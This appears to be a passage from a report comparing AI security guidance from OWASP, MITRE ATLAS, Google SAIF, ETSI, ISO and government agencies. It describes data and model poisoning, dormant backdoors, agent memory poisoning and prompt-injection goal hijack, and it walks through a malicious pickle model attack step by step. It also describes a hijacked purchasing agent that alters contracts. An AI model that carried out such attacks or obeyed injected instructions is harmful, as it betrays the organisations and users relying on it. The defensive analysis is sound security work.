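OWASP has broadened its data and model poisoning category. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covered pre-training, fine-tuning and embeddings (the lists of numbers that software uses to compare the meanings of texts). The new entry also includes documents that an application retrieves while running, and fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training. This blurs the boundary with prompt injection, since a document planted in a company's search index could now count as either.

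Supply chain and poisoning each fell one place in 2026 because excessive agency moved above them, so the drop does not show that either has become less dangerous. The codes changed with the ranks, and LLM04, which meant poisoning in 2025, now means supply chain. A contract or security questionnaire that cites a code without a year is therefore ambiguous.

### The separate list for agents and the AI Exchange

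OWASP's list for language models treats a model as one component of an application. OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025 to cover models that use tools, keep memories between sessions and act on their own. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes how generative AI went from helpful chatbots to such agents in a single year.

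More than 100 experts and practitioners worked on the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)*, drawing on guidance that OWASP had already published. The first entry is agent goal hijack, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, for instance through prompt injection. Other entries cover the supply chain for agents' tools and components, and the poisoning of an agent's memory. Memory poisoning is a particular problem because one successful injection can affect every later session that reads that memory.

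The list for agents had less experience to draw on than the one for chatbots. In the launch announcement from OWASP (2025), Tal Skverer of the security company Astrix welcomed the list but noted that agents in real use were still at an early stage. Two months later, the title of a post redirected Cline's agent, which could run commands, and this case fits the list well. The email assistant falls under both lists, and OWASP advises using both in such cases.

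OWASP's AI Exchange, an open reference on threats and controls, explains how to build each defence in much more detail than a top ten can. For example, its *Development-time threats* advises developers to protect an agent's stored plan templates from tampering and to check each new plan against policy before it runs. Its *AI Security Overview* reports that the Exchange contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282, the draft standard meant to support Article 15, and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security.

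### How MITRE ATLAS breaks an attack into steps

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE started it in 2020 with Microsoft and others, and modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. In ATLAS, a tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as avoiding detection, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Case studies list, in order, the techniques people used in particular attacks.

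ATLAS release 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026, has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so these numbers go out of date quickly.

Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, because an intruder moving through a company's network towards an AI system behaves much like any other intruder. The other two are specific to AI. "AI model access" covers the levels of access an attacker can have, from sending the model queries to holding a full copy of its weights. "AI attack staging" covers preparations for attacking the model, such as building a backdoor.

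One case study describes the two malicious models that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face in 2025. PromptRiskDB's *Malicious Models on Hugging Face* reproduces the six-step record. The last column of the table adds what a company downloading models could do about each step.

| Tactic | Step in this case | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI attack staging | The attacker hides code in a pickle file | Nothing, since this happens on the attacker's computer |
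| Resource development | The attacker uploads the model to Hugging Face | Nothing directly, though the hub can scan uploads |
| Defence evasion | The hub's scanner fails to flag the damaged file | Run its own scan and reject any file the scanner cannot read |
| Initial access | A user obtains the model | Accept only safer formats and known publishers |
| Execution | Loading the model runs the code | Load unfamiliar models on an isolated machine |
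| Command and control | The code gives the attacker control of the computer | Block that machine's connections to the outside |

The company has four chances to stop this attack, and the last two do not depend on recognising the file as malicious. Little of the case is specific to AI. Five of the six tactics come from ATT&CK, and the sixth, AI attack staging, consisted of putting ordinary malicious code into a model file.

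The matrix lists tactics roughly in the order an attacker would use them, from reconnaissance to impact, but real cases do not always follow that order. This case begins with AI attack staging, the twelfth tactic in CyberDefenders' list.

### What counts as evidence in ATLAS

MITRE (2024) describes the ATLAS case studies as based on real attacks or on realistic exercises by red teams, who attack a system to test it. CyberDefenders describes them as real attacks on real systems, which is too strong. PromptRiskDB marks each record as an attack or an exercise. In one record marked "exercise", researchers from Mithril Security put a poisoned model on Hugging Face to show that people could have downloaded it and spread its misinformation.

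PromptRiskDB labels the case in the table an "incident" and lists Hugging Face users as the target, although ReversingLabs itself doubted that the two models were a real attack.

Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
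- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Readers can now filter the matrix by these levels, which helps a small security team decide what to look at first. However, one real incident makes a technique "realized", so the level does not distinguish an attack that happened once from one that happens every day. The level also depends on people noticing attacks, so planting a few hundred documents in pre-training data could stay at a lower level for years even if someone had done it successfully.

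ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, and both numbers rose by more than half over the next eight months. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit much of the recent material to a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens. This growth depends on how much effort people put into writing up attacks, as well as how many attacks there are.

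MITRE's collection of case studies also depends on what volunteers choose to submit. The security company Trend Micro, which submitted a case study about an attack on cloud-based AI infrastructure, noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. Security firms gain publicity from a good case study, but other companies have little reason to submit their own embarrassing failures.

MITRE can at least react quickly when something new appears. In February 2026 it analysed several incidents involving OpenClaw, the AI agent that someone added to the Cline release that same month. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) explains that the team mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one could disrupt several kinds of attack. "Likeliest" in the title is an overstatement,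 though, because a technique that recurs across a few selected incidents may not be the most common elsewhere.

### Google's map of an AI system

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023. The framework centres on the SAIF Risk Map, a "conceptual system architecture" (Google, 2025) with four areas: data, infrastructure, model and application. The map also covers the data a model learned from and the machines that train and store it, whereas NIST's diagram for companies that adopt language models starts with a system that is already running.

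Google's *SAIF Risk Map* covers 15 risks, including data poisoning, prompt injection, "model source tampering" and "rogue actions". For each risk, it shows where the risk enters the system, where people may encounter or recognise it, and where they can reduce it. Code hidden in a model file fits best under model source tampering.

Separating these places is especially useful when investigating poisoning. In the email assistant, an outsider's examples enter through the data area, but a manager may be the first to see their effect, in a misleading summary in the application. An investigation that looked only at the application would miss where the examples entered.

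Google's *Risks* also assigns responsibility for the safeguards to model creators, who train or develop models for themselves or others, and model consumers, who use models to build products. Some risks are the responsibility of one group and some of both, but everyone has to carry out general governance and checking.

This division is clear when one company sells access to a model and another builds a chatbot on it. It works less well for the company with the email assistant, which is both a consumer, because it builds a product, and a creator, because it fine-tunes the model. As with ETSI's roles, the company cannot carry out a creator's duties for the pre-training data. It can use the map to see whose job that was, but it still has to decide whether to trust the result.

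Google also offers a questionnaire that applies the map to a particular organisation. According to Google's *SAIF Risk Assessment*, users answer questions about their AI systems and immediately get a list of relevant risks, with reasons and suggested safeguards. Of the three frameworks, SAIF comes closest to giving advice tailored to the user's circumstances, although the advice depends on accurate answers.

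### The handover to the Coalition for Secure AI

Google helped found the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, in July 2024. CoSAI is part of OASIS Open, an international consortium that develops open standards. In *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, Adkins and Venables (2024) argued that putting any industry framework into practice requires close collaboration and a forum for it.

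On 16 September 2025, CoSAI (2025) announced that Google had donated SAIF's data to it. The data became the CoSAI Risk Map, which now has its own working group and which the coalition has promised to keep updating. Other CoSAI groups work on topics such as secure AI-assisted programming and how to divide responsibility between organisations. Google still hosts its own version, but a company that wants to build the map into its procedures would do better to follow CoSAI's, because the coalition's other members can correct it.

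SAIF is based mainly on Google's own experience. Google says the framework was inspired by practices it already used for its software, such as code review, testing and supply chain controls, along with its knowledge of AI. Few companies have more relevant experience, and Google gives real examples of exploitation. But outsiders cannot check how it arrived at 15 risks or whether a different company would have chosen the same ones. Google trains its own leading models and employs large security teams, so its experience may be a poor guide for a small firm that downloads a model from a stranger.

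### Why none of them gives a likelihood

A company deciding how much to spend on a defence wants to know how likely the attack is. To estimate that from incidents, it needs the number of systems exposed as well as the number attacked. Suppose a database records 100 companies with a chatbot incident and 50 with an agent incident. If 100,000 companies run chatbots and 1,000 run agents, then 0.1% of companies with chatbots had a chatbot incident, and 5% of those with agents had an agent incident. Agents would rank lower by raw count, even though their incident rate is 50 times as high.

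OWASP's incident records contain no such totals, and many incidents never reach a public database. The vote does not supply those totals either, because a practitioner might rank a risk highly for being common, damaging or hard to fix. A single ranking also does not suit every application. For example, excessive agency is a small risk for a chatbot with no tools, however high that risk ranks on the list.

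Some of the people involved also have a commercial interest in the subject. The sponsors that OWASP (2026) announced in September include companies that sell AI security products, and the security company Zenity helped MITRE write its 2025 techniques for agents. Such companies may be quicker to notice the problems their products address, though people who sell defences also often see the most attacks.

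Agreement between frameworks is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people work on several of them. Zenity's co-founder publicly backs the OWASP list. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's list for agents, reports having also written the implementation guide for the UK code that became ETSI's standard (*Agentic Security*, presentation at NIST, 2026).

A company can get a better estimate from its own systems. The company with the email assistant could count how many messages from strangers the assistant reads each month, how many of those contain instructions aimed at a model, and how often the assistant then attempts an action that its rules block. These counts would still miss attacks that nobody recognised, but the company would know how many messages from strangers the assistant had read in total.

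## How the guidance compares across organisations

A company choosing safeguards for its AI assistant can consult guidance from NIST, ETSI, OWASP, MITRE and Google. National security agencies have also issued joint papers on AI security since 2023, and an international standard came out in October 2026. Nearly all of these organisations advise limiting what an AI system can access. They agree much less about model files and prompt injection.

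### The joint government papers

The series began in 2023 with *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published by the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA with 21 partner agencies, from 18 countries in all. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed. The guidelines cover AI systems from design to maintenance and are mainly for "providers", organisations that develop an AI system and sell it or put it into service under their own name.

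The later papers are narrower. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that run AI systems somebody else built. *AI Data Security* (May 2025) covers the data used to train and operate a system. It recommends a signed database that people can add to but not rewrite, so that nobody can change the data without leaving a trace. The Australian Signals Directorate first published its guidance on AI supply chains in 2025, and NCSC New Zealand issued the same guidance the following March.

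The newest paper, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers AI agents. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May as the joint work of six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The paper advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. It also suggests considering alternatives first, including dropping repetitive tasks that have little value.

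### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on security threats to AI systems, came out on 14 October 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's catalogue entry (ISS, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, 2026). It offers information and guidance, rather than requirements, to organisations of any size that develop or use AI.

*ISO/IEC 27090*, ISO27001security's independent guide to the standard of the same name, reports that work on the standard began in 2022. The standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data poisoning, model poisoning and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, explaining how the attack works, what harm it could do, and how to detect and reduce it. An annex shows which stage of a system's life and which assets each attack affects.

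ISO27001security criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders. Accidents arguably belong elsewhere, but the point about insiders is fair, as the reported attack by a ByteDance intern suggests.

### Seven controls side by side

The table compares the European standard with the joint government papers. "Required" means that a company must adopt the control to claim that it follows the standard. "Mentioned" means that a document discusses the control without clearly recommending it. The last column gives examples rather than marks because NIST's controls are still an outline, and OWASP, ATLAS and SAIF are organised by risk or attack rather than by numbered provision.

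| Control | European standard (EN 304 223) | Joint government papers | Examples from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record data sources | Required (5.2.4-2) | Recommended (2023, "Document your data, models and prompts"; 2025, practice 1) | NIST lists checks on a component's origin as a possible control |
| Verify data integrity | Required in general terms (5.2.1-2, 5.2.1-4.1) | Recommended (2025, practice 2 and "Hash verification") | NIST's taxonomy suggests checking downloads against hashes |
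| Use safe file formats | Absent | Mentioned (2024, "Validate the AI system before and during use") | NIST's 2023 taxonomy recommended safetensors |
| Sign models | Absent, though hashes are required (5.2.4-1.2) | Recommended, with hashes as an alternative (2023, "Protect your model continuously") | OpenSSF publishes a standard for signing models |
| Separate untrusted text from instructions | Absent | Recommended (2026, "Controlled context") | NIST's taxonomy suggests marking outside text |
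| Limit permissions | Required (5.1.2-6) | Recommended (2023, "Design your system for security"; 2026, "Privileges and authentication") | OWASP recommends fewer tools with narrower permissions |
| Test against adaptive attackers | Absent, though security testing is required (5.2.5-1) | Mentioned, as red teaming (2026, "Red teaming") | NIST staff wrote new attacks for the model they were testing |

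The government papers are weakest on file formats. The NSA mentions safetensors only as an example of a file a company might encrypt, and does not recommend it over pickle. The supply chain guidance seems to go further. Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Signals Directorate adopted guidance on artificial intelligence and machine learning* lists "serialisation attacks" among the risks the guidance covers and secure files among the remedies.

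The gap on adaptive testing is easier to overlook, because nearly everyone recommends testing of some kind. A company could replay a list of old attacks and believe that it had done enough. NIST's agent-hijacking test showed that this is a mistake. The agencies recommend red teaming, which is better than a fixed list because red teamers usually change their approach when something fails. But the agencies do not ask for testers who know how the defence works, and many published defences failed when tested by people who had that knowledge.

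### Who has to act

NCSC and its partners place the main responsibility on providers, because users rarely have the information or expertise to judge an AI component. They say a provider that cannot remove a risk should warn users and explain how to use the component safely. ETSI instead divides the duties among developers, system operators and data custodians.

*AI Data Security* places the first responsibility for poisoned data on the people who compile datasets. They should certify that, as far as they could tell, a dataset contained nothing malicious when they published it. The developer of a model should likewise certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. This is easy to certify because it covers only what the developer knows, so a developer who had never noticed 250 poisoned documents could do so in good faith.

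These arrangements work best when the supplier is an established company with a contract. A company that downloads an open model from a hub may have no agreement with the person who uploaded it. If the company then builds an email assistant on that model and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes a provider itself under the 2023 definition. It must then give its staff a secure system, and may have nobody to ask for help.

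The NSA is more realistic about anonymously uploaded models because it tells the organisation running the model to inspect it. But it also asks that organisation to get a threat model from the system's main developer, and an anonymous uploader is unlikely to provide one.

### How specific the advice is

The guidance varies in detail, as the advice on permissions shows. ETSI covers the subject in one provision. In 2023, the NCSC and its partners recommended least privilege and "appropriate restrictions" on an AI component's actions, without specifying which restrictions were appropriate.

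The 2026 paper on agents is much more concrete. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and to use short-lived credentials for its most sensitive actions. Software should check an agent's permissions at every request, and agents should not be able to change their own permissions. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

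The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the danger with a hypothetical purchasing agent. A company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when the agent goes into use. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on. The attacker can now use the agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Checking every request would help only if the rules also limited which payments the agent could approve.

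The agencies also suggest separating agents that read from agents that act, and explicitly limiting what an agent can plan. Both ideas resemble Willison's two-model design and CaMeL. The agencies do not explain in the paper how to implement either idea, so a developer would still need the research literature.

Detailed advice can go out of date quickly. *AI Data Security* suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples. The 250-document experiment undercut this advice later the same year, so a company should not rely on a large dataset to dilute poisoned data.

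The same paper suggests that a gradual decline in a model's performance probably comes from changes in the data it receives, while a sudden decline points to an attack. This distinction may help detect crude poisoning, but a backdoor causes neither kind of decline until someone uses the trigger, and an attacker may use it only once.

The agencies acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to filter web data. They call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and ask developers for evidence that their filters work. This is more useful to a buyer than a list of approved techniques, because the buyer can at least ask what the filter missed in tests.

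### Whether anyone checks

No agency inspects companies to see whether they follow the joint papers. The Australian Signals Directorate leaves each organisation to decide which supply chain measures to prioritise, based on its own risk assessment. Vassilev and colleagues likewise describe NIST's taxonomy as voluntary guidance.

ETSI's standard has firmer wording but is also voluntary, and it recommends independent security testers but does not require them. The NSA also advises companies to have outside experts audit a system and try to break into it before it goes into use.

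*AI Data Security* encourages buyers to require formal certification that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. The supplier issues this certificate, so it is not an independent check. A buyer would learn more from the supplier's records and test results, which the agencies also recommend reviewing where possible.

EN 304 223 does not require suppliers to sign their models or test against adaptive attackers, so a customer that wants either will have to write it into the contract.

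### Prompt injection as a lasting risk

The agencies have become more pessimistic about prompt injection. Their 2023 guidelines mentioned it only in the introduction, as an example of an attack on language models. The most relevant safeguard in those guidelines was to check and sanitise inputs. A year later, the NSA recommended the same approach and said it would reduce prompt injection, among other problems.

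In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned that prompt injection will "remain a residual risk" that no product can fully remove, The Record reported.

The 2026 paper on agents, which the UK centre helped write, combines the two views. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still recommend filters for prompt injection, but say that input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks. They also recommend a clear instruction hierarchy, in which the model prioritises some sources over others, "to ensure" that the agent behaves as intended. "Ensure" is too strong, because the model can still follow the wrong text.

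Their advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks offers better protection because it limits the damage whatever wording an attacker uses. Taken literally, it would rule out the company's email assistant, because staff mailboxes contain sensitive material and the paper gives an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of excessive permissions. The company could instead run the assistant on a shared mailbox for public enquiries, with no access to private mail, and have staff send the replies.

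These views lead companies to spend differently. A company that expects a technical fix may buy a filter and give the assistant full access. One that expects some attacks to succeed will spend more on narrow permissions and human approval, and may give up some features.

### A small firm and a pickle file

Suppose a firm with ten employees finds an open model that suits its customer-service work. The model is available only as a pickle file, which contains malicious code. The firm has no security specialist and follows whichever guidance document it reads first.

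A firm deciding whether to use a model file that isn't in the safetensors format would get the most direct answer from NIST's 2023 taxonomy, which recommended safetensors. A firm that followed this advice would look for a different model, but NIST dropped the recommendation from the current edition. The supply chain guidance would probably also lead the firm to avoid the file, given its remedy for serialisation attacks.

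Under the 2023 government guidelines, the firm could use the file if it took precautions. The NCSC and its partners advise treating saved model weights as untrusted code, scanning them and opening them in isolation. They also recommend checking that the library used to load the model can stop an untrusted file from running code. The advice also applies to formats other than pickle, and the guidelines cite a malicious TensorFlow model as an example. The firm would be reasonably safe if it followed all of this advice.

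The NSA similarly advises firms to inspect a downloaded model in a separate secure area before running it in the main company network, using a scanner for malicious code if one is available. The separate area matters more than the scanner, because a scanner can miss an attack.

A ten-person firm may struggle to tell which parts of the NSA's paper apply to it. For example, the paper recommends requiring two people to control access to model weights and storing the weights in a protected vault or a hardware security module, a device built to guard cryptographic keys. These are sensible ways to prevent theft of a secret model, but they achieve little for a model that anyone can download. A firm using a downloadable model should still make sure that nobody alters its copy.

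Other documents could leave the firm exposed. ETSI requires fresh evaluations of released models but does not mention that loading a model can run code, so the firm might load the file on an ordinary office computer to evaluate it. *AI Data Security* would lead the firm to ask about the training data, which might be clean. A hash check would not help if the attacker had published the hash.

The 2026 paper on agents recommends using outside components only from trusted sources. This could stop the attack if the uploader was unknown, but not if the attacker had taken over a respected account.

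The firm would learn from OWASP's supply chain entry that malicious pickle files exist, and from the ATLAS case study how such an attack unfolds. The closest match in Google's SAIF is the broader risk of "model source tampering", which a newcomer might not connect with a file format. ISO27001security's list of attacks from ISO/IEC 27090 does not include malicious model files, but the list is only a selection.

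### Whether following guidance reduces incidents

None of the joint papers gives figures on whether organisations that followed its advice had fewer incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that tests of AI agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They say these limitations can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

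The evidence is better for some individual controls. Restricted loading and CaMeL did well in tests, while filters mostly failed against adaptive attackers. A company therefore has better reason to adopt restricted loading or limits on an agent's actions than to put equal effort into every recommendation in a document.

A study of whether guidance reduces incidents would need to be large. Suppose 1% of firms have a serious AI security incident each year, and following a set of guidance halves that to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 firms in each group for a year. They would also need to assign the guidance at random. Firms that choose to follow it probably take security more seriously already, and they may report more incidents because they keep better logs.

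Researchers could learn something sooner by offering each firm, with its consent, a harmless test model in pickle format and recording whether anyone loaded it on an ordinary work computer. If 40% of firms without the guidance did so, compared with 20% of those with it, about 80 firms in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The trial would show whether the guidance had helped small firms recognise a dangerous file, but not how often real attackers succeed.
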